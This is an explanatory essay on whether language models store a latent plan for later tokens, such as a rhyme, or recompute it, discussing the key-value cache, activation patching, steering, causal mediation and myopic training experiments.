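# Do language models store a plan for their response or recompute it at every token?

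## What would it mean for a model to store a plan or to recompute it?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. To produce an answer, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Although each step adds only one token, researchers can often learn something from the network's internal activity about words that will appear several steps later, and they can sometimes change those words by changing that activity. They call this latent planning because the plan, if there is one, does not appear in the text.

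A plan of this kind has to get from the place where the network forms it to the place where the network produces the later word. The network might compute the plan once, store it and read it back, or it might recompute the plan each time it is needed. In one sense, every current language model does both, and we have to set that sense aside before the question is worth asking.

Rhyming verse has become the usual test case because the end of one line constrains how the next one ends. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the example of a model that continues the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The source word, "fright", sets the rhyme. The newline token then ends the first line, and the model composes the second. Qwen and Llama models treat the comma and the line break as a single token, while Gemma models have one token for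 each. If every word is one token, "night" is the eighth token after the newline, which is also the average distance in Ma and Rui's collection of couplets.

### How the network arrives at one token

The models discussed here are transformers, which have one position for each token. At each position, a vector (a list of numbers) passes up through a stack of layers. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the vector has 5,376 entries and there are 62 layers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

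A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and only ever from earlier positions to later ones. It consists of many attention heads working side by side. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, a head reads the residual streams at the positions so far, settles how much weight to give each, gathers information from them and writes the result into the stream at the current position. In symbols, the network multiplies the residual vectors by fixed matrices of weights to get a query $Q_p$ at the current position $p$, and a key $K_j$ and a value $V_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $p$. The head's output is then

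$$\sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj} V_j, \qquad \alpha_{pj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{Q_p \cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the query at "the" matches the key at "fright", much of the value at "fright" ends up at "the". A post titled *an analogy for understanding transformers* pictures a line of people, each holding a token and trying to guess the token of the person in front. Attention heads are the questions they can put to everyone standing behind them, and the MLP is the thinking each person does alone.

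After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The model therefore predicts "night" from the vector at "the", the seventh position after the newline, and whatever makes "night" likely has to be in that vector by the end of the last layer. It can get there only from the token "the" itself or through attention to earlier positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions.

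An attention head in a given layer reads the earlier positions' states at that layer, not their final states, which limits when later positions can use a plan. The essay *information flow in transformers* illustrates this with the words "Fido is a". The first attention step finds at each of the three positions only what the network has computed from that word alone, "in ignorance of the rest of the text". Similarly, the first 30 layers of every later position cannot read something that forms at the newline in layer 30. No attention head can read what forms in the final layer, as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, so that information can affect the rest of the line only by affecting which token comes next.

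### Why the key-value cache does not settle the matter

Only one token is new at each step. Later tokens don't affect the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of computing them again. When the network processes "the", it takes the keys and values for "fright" and the newline from the cache rather than processing those tokens a second time.

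It is tempting to conclude that the plan sits in the cache and that the model therefore stores it. The opposite conclusion is about as tempting. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as one function applied over and over to a growing sequence:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network together with the rule for picking a token, and $\oplus$ means appending. On this account, only the text persists from one step to the next, and the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room who loses all memory every ten seconds and, in each interval, can only read a whiteboard and add one word to it.

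A model's cache of keys and values can be rebuilt from the tokens alone. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show that keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream, so they can be recomputed from the residual vectors, which at the bottom of the stack only encode the tokens. They also generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), and got the same tokens every time. Companies that run language models depend on being able to rebuild the cache. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) describes a server that, when it runs out of GPU memory, discards the cache of a half-finished answer and later rebuilds it in a single pass over the prompt and the tokens written so far. *Making Preemption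 Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) still lists this as one of the two ways servers resume an interrupted request, the other being to store the cache in ordinary memory.

Rounding can make a model produce different text with the cache than without it. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on school mathematics problems both ways, in 16-bit arithmetic and for up to 128 tokens, and the two texts differed at some point in every case. The two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the sum when the numbers are rounded. In 32-bit arithmetic no token changed. The perfect match that Qasim and colleagues report does not really conflict with this, since their runs were much shorter and their proof assumes that the operations happen in the same order. A rounding difference changes a token only where two candidates have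 almost equal scores, but the texts diverge after that. This makes it harder to compare long outputs in experiments, but it gives no reason to think that the cache holds a planned rhyme that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

So a server can drop the cache halfway through the second line and, rounding aside, the couplet will still end in "night". This does not show that the model recomputes its plan in the sense that matters here, because rebuilding the cache also rebuilds the newline's keys and values. If, before the deletion, the model got the rhyme at "the" by attending to the newline, it still does so afterwards. The same would be true with caching switched off, when the network processes the newline again for every word of the second line. Caching determines when the hardware does the arithmetic, but whether a model stores a plan depends on which positions information passes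 through on its way to the later word.

The same problem affects the claim that the plan is "an implicit function of the prompt". Under greedy decoding, each new token is a function of the prompt and the tokens generated so far, so the whole second line is a function of the prompt. Random sampling changes little, because the random seed can be counted as part of the input, as Levy and colleagues do. This holds both for a network that chooses "night" at the newline and for one that computes nothing about rhyme until it reaches "the", so the claim cannot distinguish them in an unedited run. It fails only when a researcher changes an activation during a run. The cache then contains something that the tokens do not imply, and rebuilding it from the text would erase the change, except for any effect it had already had on the words.

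### Four routes from "fright" to "night"

Suppose the network chooses candidate words for the end of the second line at the newline. Attention heads there copy the sound of "fright", later layers turn the sound into candidates such as "night" or "light", and positions near the end of the second line attend to the newline and read a candidate from it. This would be a stored plan, meaning information about later output that the network computes at one position and later positions read. Researchers would then expect to find a planning site, a position and layer where replacing the activations changes the planned output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an account for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ends with "rabbit".

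But the newline could also play no role. Attention heads at "end" or "the" might attend directly to "fright", retrieve its sound and combine it with the meaning of the line so far. The network would then be recomputing the plan, which means deriving it again from the prompt or the text when needed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes roughly this kind of circuit in Qwen-3 models, where features that mark the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the end of the first line. A model could recompute the plan only once, shortly before the rhyme, or at each position of the second line.

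The distinction between a stored plan and a look-up is less sharp than the names suggest, because even a pure look-up reads a stored result from the cache. The network worked out how "fright" sounds at that word's position and left the result there. The difference is in what the stored result is about. The sound of "fright" is a fact about a word in the prompt and would be the same if no second line followed, whereas a vector at the newline that stands for "this line will end in *night*" is about the output. An intermediate case is a vector that marks a coming word in "-ight" without fixing which word. It is about the output but leaves most of the choice open, so one could reasonably call it a stored constraint and hesitate to call it a stored plan.

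An early influence can also reach later output through the text itself. Even without the first line, "night" is the obvious continuation of "and hoped that dawn would end the", whether or not it has to rhyme. So if something at the newline made "dawn" more likely, "dawn", once written, can lead to "night" without any further influence from the newline. A text-carried effect is an influence that reaches later output only because it changed tokens already written. Levy and colleagues had this route in mind, though they were studying the long written reasoning that some models produce before an answer, where each step writes down a result for the next step to use.

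Another possibility is that many positions hold the same information. The newline, "and" and "hoped" can all attend to "fright", or to one another, and each may end up with a vector that contains the rhyme. "The" could then read it from any of them. In that case the network does store something, but the plan isn't in any single place, and deleting the copy at the newline might change nothing.

A model can combine these routes. Each attention head spreads its weights over all earlier positions, a layer has many heads, and their outputs are added into one vector. The score for "night" may therefore depend partly on the newline, partly on "fright" and more heavily on "dawn". Each route's contribution can also change along the line. For example, a plan at the newline might determine the choice of "dawn", and a look-up might then determine the last word. The contributions probably depend on the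 couplet as well. The words "dawn would end the" already make "night" likely, so a rhyme mechanism can add little, but if the second line began "and then she saw a", the rhyme would depend almost entirely on that mechanism. For a given model, it is useful to find out how much each route contributes, at what point in the line, and whether another would take over if one failed. Interventions can at least partly separate the routes, because an edit at a given place should have a different effect under each one.

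### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. First, given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at a position $n + k$ with $k > 1$. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to produce a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that lead up to $t$ and make it fit. They call this backward planning. In the couplet, forward planning would mean that a representation of "night" at the newline causes the model to output "night" eight tokens later. Backward planning would mean that this representation also causes the model to write "dawn would end the", which it would be unlikely to write if the line were going to end in "light".

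They contrast two short sentences. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital may be, so the representation probably plays no part in producing it, and there is no backward planning. By contrast, the next word in "Someone who handles financial records is" should be "an" rather than "a" because of "accountant", which is not yet in the text.

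Lindsey and colleagues call the alternative to planning improvisation: the model writes the line without regard to its ending, and chooses a rhyming word only when it has to produce one. A model that improvises needs to look up the earlier rhyme word only at the end of the line. Information that first arrives at "the" comes too late to have shaped "dawn", three positions earlier, so convincing evidence of backward planning would rule out a single late look-up as the whole explanation. It would not establish that the model stored a plan, because a network could also write toward its rhyme by looking up "fright" again at every position and deriving a target word each time.

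### Why decoding a future word does not show that the model uses it

Much of the evidence for latent planning has come from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a later token from the vector at an earlier position. Ma and Rui's probes compute $\operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector and training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. If a probe predicts "night" from the newline far better than chance, the newline vector contains information about the ending, but this doesn't show that any later computation uses that information.

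A probe can predict many of a model's future tokens even when the model has no need to plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. For couplets, Ma and Rui suggest an explanation without planning, which they call passive attention accumulation. If the newline attends strongly to "fright", for whatever reason, its vector will contain the sound of "fright", and a probe can learn to predict a likely rhyme from that sound even if no later position attends to the newline. More generally, greedy decoding is deterministic, so the prompt fixes the second line, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could work that line out from any vector that preserves enough of the prompt. Linear probes are deliberately weak, which reduces this problem, but even a weak probe could plausibly get from "-ight" to "night".

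Ma and Rui therefore distinguish a planning-compatible representation from a causally active planning site. A position has a planning-compatible representation if a probe decodes the rhyme much better from it than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its vector with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output. In most of the models they tested, the newline met at most the first criterion.

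To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. In activation patching, they run the model on a second prompt, for example with "fear" in place of "fright", save the activation at one position and layer, and substitute it for the corresponding activation in the original run. If the second line now becomes "and hoped that someone would appear", that activation affected the line. Steering instead adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, often the average difference between activations on prompts with one rhyme and prompts with another.

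Transcoder features allow finer edits. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that researchers train to imitate an MLP using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit, or feature, ideally stands for one concept, such as "rabbit" or a particular vowel sound, and researchers can switch it off or amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which each feature writes to several layers. Their method keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. Researchers can therefore use it to trace what travels from the newline to a later word, but they can learn much less from it about why attention goes to the newline and not to "fright".

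## Which interventions could tell the possibilities apart?

If researchers change an activation at the newline and the couplet then ends in "appear" instead of "night", they know that the activation can affect the rhyme, but not how. The model might have stored a plan at the newline, recomputed the rhyme from the source word, chosen the rhyme based on the words it had already written, or used copies of the rhyme at several positions. Only some edits have different effects under these four possibilities, and following an edit through the network helps show which ones do.

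### Where an edit goes

In a typical experiment, researchers edit the newline's residual stream while the model processes the prompt, then let the model write the second line without further edits. Although they edit only one position, the edit persists throughout the line because the newline's cached keys and values are computed from the edited vector. The model's attention heads therefore attend to the same edited keys and values when it chooses the last word as when it chose the first.

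Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used this fact to build a steering method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They process the prompt normally, add vectors to the cached keys and values at one prompt position in every layer, and generate the answer from the altered cache with no further edits. Caching is a convenience here too, because a program without a cache can reapply the edit at every step. Jacopin's program for testing the newline does this, since it processes the whole text again for each new token and the edit would otherwise be lost after the first word.

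An edit that researchers switch off after a few tokens also stays in the cache. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer the last token of the prompt, and sometimes the first few generated tokens, and then stop. Later positions are not edited directly but can still attend to the steered ones.

If researchers change the newline's vector after layer $\ell$, its keys and values in layers 1 to $\ell$ stay the same, so later positions can read the edit only from layer $\ell+1$ upward. In a model with 62 layers, later positions can read an edit made after layer 40 only in the top 22 layers.

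An edit can therefore be made at too late or too early a layer. If later positions read the rhyme from the newline in layer 20, an edit after layer 25 doesn't change what they read. If the edit comes after layer 10 and the newline position reads the sound of "fright" in layer 15, the old rhyme is added to the new one. For this reason, Ma and Rui and Jacopin both patched each layer in turn and also all layers of a position at once, which replaces every key and value that later positions could read there.

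Repeating the edits at each layer can also show at which layer information moves between tokens. An edit at "fright" stops working above the last layer at which a later position copies the word's sound from it. If that position is the newline, edits at the newline should start to work at about the same layer.

### What each possibility predicts

The table gives predictions for pure cases. The edits push the rhyme from "-ight" towards "-ear". The persistent edit starts at the newline and continues at every generated position. In the last row, the only intervention is blocking attention from the second line to the newline.

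| Intervention | Stored plan at the newline | Plan recomputed from the source word | Effect carried by the text | Copies at several positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at the source word | New rhyme in low layers, old rhyme once the newline has read the word | New rhyme in all layers below those where late positions read the word | New rhyme only if the early words change | New rhyme in low layers, weak effect once the copies exist |
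| Edit at the newline | New rhyme | Old rhyme | New rhyme only if the early words change | Old rhyme, or the new one some of the time |
| Persistent edit | New rhyme, little more often than with the newline edit alone | New rhyme, although the newline edit alone fails | New rhyme, helped by the direct push on the last word | New rhyme, more often than with the newline edit alone |
| Edit switched off after a few tokens | New rhyme | Old rhyme | New rhyme if the words already written lead to it | Depends on how many copies the edit covered |
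| Attention to the newline blocked | Rhyme lost, unless the model falls back on the source word | Rhyme kept, but lost if the block is on the source word | Rhyme kept if the block starts after the early words | Rhyme kept until the block covers every copy |

No single intervention distinguishes all four possibilities. If an edit at the newline produces the new rhyme, the model may have stored a plan there, or the edit may have changed the first few words, which then led to the rhyme. If the edit fails, the model may be looking up the source word or may have other copies of the plan. A persistent edit would succeed under all four possibilities, so its success is informative only when compared with the result of an edit at one position.

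Blocking attention is the only test in the table that leaves all the activations at the suspected site unchanged. Researchers zero the weights that later positions give to the site. But a head's weights have to add up to one, so the newline's share goes to other positions, which may well include "fright". The block can thus strengthen a look-up that contributes little in a normal run.

### Crossing edited activations with edited text

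To separate a stored plan from a text-carried effect, researchers can vary the activations and the text independently. They first generate a second line without the edit and another with it, and remove the last word of each. They then give both unfinished lines to the model twice, once with the edit at the newline and once without, and let it supply the last word. This makes four conditions. Let $R_{at}$ be the share of last words that have the new rhyme, where $a$ is 1 if the activations are edited and 0 if they are clean, and $t$ is 1 or 0 in the same way for the text. Then

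$$\text{total effect} = R_{11} - R_{00}$$

$$\text{activation-carried effect} = R_{10} - R_{00}$$

$$\text{text-carried effect} = R_{01} - R_{00}$$

In the condition $R_{01}$, the model reads words that it wrote under the edit, but its cache is rebuilt from those words alone. In $R_{10}$, it reads the original words and can still attend to the edited newline. Positions in the second line may pick up the new rhyme from the newline and pass it to the last position, so the activation-carried effect includes this indirect route as well as direct reading by the last position.

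The two separate effects need not add up to the total. What remains is

$$R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00},$$

which is positive if the new words and the edited state achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. For example, "and hoped that someone would" leaves room for "appear", but the model may choose "appear" only if something also calls for the rhyme.

Here are invented numbers for two imaginary models in which the edit looks equally successful:

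| Invented example | $R_{00}$ | $R_{10}$ | $R_{01}$ | $R_{11}$ | Total | Activation-carried | Text-carried | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 42% | 12% | 62% | 60 points | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 2% | 4% | 58% | 62% | 60 points | 2 | 56 | 2 |

An ordinary steering experiment measures only $R_{00}$ and $R_{11}$, so it would find no difference between these models. In model A, most of the effect remains when the words are held fixed, so it must reach later positions through activations. In model B, the edit changes the early words, and the newline has little effect after that.

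Statisticians call this kind of division causal mediation analysis. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines the natural direct effect as the part of an effect that does not pass through a chosen mediator, with the mediator held at its original value. If the mediator is the text, the natural direct effect is the activation-carried effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applied the same analysis to hints in a prompt, separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning the model writes first. Some of a hint's effect went through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

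Work on steering and rhyme has already used parts of this design. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at its paragraph breaks to reduce expressions of doubt, then ran 789 of the steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model again, with and without steering. Both runs used the same text from the steered answers, so this corresponds to comparing $R_{11}$ with $R_{01}$. Steering strongly changed the probabilities of the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after a steered break. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed very little.

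In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measure each route separately for rhyme. First, they feed the model a couplet it wrote without steering, steer it towards another rhyme at the end of the first line, and count the positions in the second line where its predictions change. As in $R_{10}$, the text is clean and the activations are edited, but this measure covers the whole line, not just the rhyme. Second, they take a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", delete its last word and the entire first line, and ask the model to finish it. If the model writes "trick" or another word in "-ick" more often than chance, the remaining words alone make that rhyme more likely. This test is stricter than $R_{01}$, where the original source word is still present and favours the old rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen come closest to the full design, testing both steered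 and unsteered Qwen-3 models on both original and steered lines.

The results depend partly on the scale of measurement. If a clean line ends in "once upon a", no state at the newline is likely to make the model write anything but "time", and the activation-carried effect will look like zero even if the last position does read the newline. A continuous measure would reveal a push too small to change the word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the difference between two words' logits, the scores the network turns into probabilities. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

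The choice of scale also affects the remainder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the edited state and the edited words each independently add 2 to the log-odds of the new rhyme. From a baseline of 2%, either one alone raises the probability to about 13%, and both together raise it to about 53%. The total effect is 51 percentage points. Each route accounts for 11, which leaves 29, even though the routes do not interact on the log-odds scale. It is therefore worth reporting results on both scales.

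### When an edit has no effect

A failed edit at the newline is weak evidence that the model has no plan there, because the edit may have used the wrong direction. A steering vector or transcoder feature is a researcher's guess about how the network represents a rhyme, and the edit's effect can depend heavily on that guess. In one of Jacopin's tests on a small Qwen-3 model, one choice of feature multiplied the probability of the target word by 3.5 and another multiplied it by 33,860. Jacopin also chose features because they promote particular words, and notes that they would not detect a plan in some other form.

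The right direction can also be too weak. The best steering strength in Jacopin's seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme ranged from 1 to 25. Weakness is a particular problem when researchers compare a newline edit with a persistent one, because the persistent edit acts at many positions and so delivers more in total. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for matching the two. If adding a vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$ has a certain effect on the output of an attention head, a single edit at position $j$ has approximately the same effect if its strength is

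$$\beta^* = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the weight that the head gives to position $i$. If a head attends equally to the newline and the seven words after it, the newline edit must be eight times as strong. If the head gives the newline only a hundredth of the total, it must be a hundred times as strong, and an edit of that size may disrupt the model in other ways. The rule holds exactly only if the edits leave the attention weights alone, and it concerns one head at one moment. But it shows why "persistent works, single fails" could be a difference in dose.

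Activation patching doesn't require guessing a direction or strength, because the inserted vector comes from the model's own run on another prompt. The two prompts should be as similar as possible. Otherwise the patch would carry over other content, and a change in the rhyme might come from the new topic. Jacopin used pairs that are identical up to the newline except for the word that sets the rhyme.

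Even a well-aimed edit must be tested on enough samples. Jacopin's first steering experiment on whole lines used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, so it could not distinguish a success rate near zero from any other rate below 40%. The repeat experiment used 180 to 720 lines per condition and could detect success rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model.

None of these precautions helps if the model has the rhyme in more than one place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such arrangements as OR gates, in which either of two components is enough, so disabling only one changes nothing. Maar and colleagues found something like this in Gemma-3-27B. When they blocked attention to the source word alone or to the newline alone, the model still rhymed well, and only blocking both seriously impaired its rhyming. Testing only the newline might have suggested that it plays no part. In an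 AND gate, both components are necessary, so disabling either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a run where both are wrong does not bring the behaviour back. Researchers therefore need to test both disabling and restoring components, and for a suspected OR gate they need to intervene on several sites together.

An intact source word can also counteract an edit. After researchers have put "-ear" at the newline, "fright" is still in the prompt with its original keys and values. The newline's higher layers and every position in the second line can attend to it. Maar and colleagues suggest that this is why steering works slightly less well at the newline than at the source word, even in the models where both work. One could test this explanation by blocking attention to "fright" while the newline edit is in place. If the edit then becomes effective, later positions can use information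 from the newline, and the source word had been outweighing the edit.

### When an edit works

Positive results are also hard to interpret. Success in that last test shows that the model can read a rhyme from the newline, but it may never do so in an unedited run. For example, a model might look up the rhyme at "fright" whenever it needs one, using attention heads that search earlier positions for a strong signal of line-ending sound. If researchers insert such a signal at the newline, the heads may copy it from there. The edit would then succeed even though the newline plays no role when the model writes the couplet without intervention. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their patching experiments leave this possibility open, even for the one model in which the newline had a large effect.

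An edit that merely damages the model will often destroy the old rhyme, so the effects above are measured by new rhymes rather than lost ones. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the source word with zeros or with a vector from a sentence about the weather. Each control produced the new rhyme at most occasionally, whereas real patches for the "fright" and "fear" prompts produced it in up to 96% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. The patch therefore worked because of its content, but the controls cannot show whether the network normally uses such content at that position.

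An edited vector can also be unlike anything the network produces naturally. This is more likely with steering than with patching. Maar and colleagues, for instance, steer by multiplying the average difference between two rhymes by 1.5. But patching one part of the network while leaving the rest alone can also create unnatural combinations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found unnatural representations across a wide range of methods. Many are harmless, but the paper uses constructed examples to show that others can activate normally inactive pathways and still give the result that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

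It is not clear how often this happens in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues demonstrated successful patches that worked through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common these are. To test methods of detecting misleading interventions against a known answer, the paper adds hidden pathways to a real pretrained model. These pathways have no effect on the model's ordinary prompts.

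A successful insertion is best paired with a removal. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, inserting a state can show that it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing or corrupting it can show that it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If inserting "-ear" at the newline makes the model write "appear", and blocking attention to an unedited newline makes it stop producing "night", a stored plan becomes much more credible. If the behaviour survives the removal, that does not refute a stored plan, because another path may be enough to produce the behaviour on its own (an OR gate).

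Where an edit works best is a poor guide to where the model plans, because the last position before output has the most leverage for almost any edit. After the final layer, the network scores each word $w$ by multiplying the vector at the last position with a fixed vector $u_w$. Adding $v$ to that position therefore changes the score by

$$u_w \cdot v,$$

and nothing else has to happen. Almost any $v$ will favour some words over others. If researchers add $v$ at the newline instead, an attention head at the last position has to pick it up. With attention weight $\alpha$ and the head's fixed matrix $M$, the change in the score is

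$$\alpha \, u_w \cdot M v.$$

This simplification ignores normalisation, later layers and any change in $\alpha$, but it shows that the effect can shrink if $\alpha$ is small or if $M$ removes the part of $v$ that favours the rhyme. An edit in a middle layer of the last position has a similar advantage, since the residual stream carries it to later layers without attention. Jacopin found that even randomly chosen features usually have their greatest effect at the last position.

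All four possibilities are therefore compatible with a sweep across positions in which the edit has its largest effect just before the rhyme. Testing whether an edit several words earlier has any effect is more informative. A persistent edit can also force a rhyme without changing a plan, because it eventually covers the last position before the rhyme.

An edit at the newline can also have this kind of influence, but over a different word. When the prompt ends there, the newline comes right before the first word of the second line. The edit can change that word and then have no further influence through the cache, while the rest of the line follows from the new first word. If that word has the new rhyme and the model happens to repeat it at the end of the line, a simple count of rhymes will include the result as a success, even though the edit affected the ending only through the first word.

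## Does training reward a model for preparing information for later tokens?

An edit can show that later positions are able to read a rhyme from the newline, but not why the network would have stored one there. During training, the network's output at the newline is scored only on how well it predicts the next token, "and", which would fit almost any rhyme. But later positions attend to the newline, so the loss on later tokens also trains the computation there.

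### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Developers first train a language model on existing text. The network processes a passage in a single pass and, at each position $i$, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i),$$

and training reduces the sum of these losses. The gradient records how fast the sum changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

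Every position uses the same weights $\theta$. To trace where the gradient comes from, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The loss at position $j$ depends on all copies up to $j$, so the gradient splits into two sums:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \underbrace{\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{own next token}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

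The terms with $j > i$ link an earlier position to a later loss. Let $i$ be the newline and $j$ the word "the" before "night". If the network gives "night" a low probability, the loss at $j$ is high, and its gradient flows back into the vector at "the", through attention into the newline's keys and values, and then into the layers that computed them. Other paths go through the words in between.

The attention weight that "the" gives to the newline or to "fright" also scales the gradient that reaches that token's value. If "the" already attends mainly to "fright", training will mainly improve the information at "fright", and likewise for the newline. Training on later tokens therefore improves useful information at whichever positions those tokens already attend to, which could support either a stored plan or a look-up.

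### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an earlier position might contain information that helps at later positions. In pre-caching, the network computes features at the earlier position that do not help predict the next token but are likely to help predict later ones. According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are best for predicting the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so they are available later without any special preparation.

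This distinction is independent of the one between stored and recomputed plans. The sound of "fright" does little to predict the next token, which is a comma or a line break, so computing the sound at that word is pre-caching, even if the model has no plan and only looks the sound up at the end of the next line. But if a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an", the planned word helps predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Wu and colleagues study representations that do not help predict the next token, whereas backward planning requires the planned word to affect the words before it. Evidence of pre-caching can therefore show that training favours stored information, but not that the information is a plan, or that a model stores the plan for a particular couplet.

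### Training without the later losses

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues train networks without the second sum. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, but the training program treats the earlier vectors as constants when it computes the gradient. Wu and colleagues call this myopic training. Ideally, it ends with weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

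which means that no other weights would predict the current token better, given a past computed with $\tilde\theta$. Their proof that training reaches such weights assumes, among other things, a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one is the myopia gap.

They first built a task that is hard to do without pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

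$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, but it may help with any of the next ten outputs. A two-layer network can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. A network that does not prepare the sines has to compute all ten in one layer. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

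| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Linear probes on the ordinary networks recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the previous ten after the second, as expected if the networks use the pre-caching solution. At $p = 0.01$, the chance that no later output uses a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, yet the network still learned to compute it in advance. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach a network to prepare information specifically for later tokens, even when they rarely use it.

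The effect was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token, the myopic one 3.40, and a third network that could not use earlier tokens at all 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary network and by 1.93 nats, about 94% as much, in the myopic one, whose computation at each token was not trained to reduce the loss on later tokens. On longer texts from books, the myopic network did slightly better than the ordinary one at the first few positions, where few earlier tokens are available, and then fell behind.

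They also tested how much worse the ordinary network predicts the next token because it also prepares information for later ones. Another network read the ordinary network's stored states but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so the two tasks seem to conflict little at this network size.

Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models, a family of open models with sizes here from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap widened with size. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grew with scale in Qwen-3. But all the Pythia models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching they had already learned. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, which is enough for a couplet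 but too short to show planning for a long answer.

### What later work adds

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a far larger gap. Its very small models, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. The models and texts differ from those of Wu and colleagues, and the training method may differ too. Wu and colleagues let a later loss adjust the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after that step. This would make it harder for a myopic network to learn to use attention at all.

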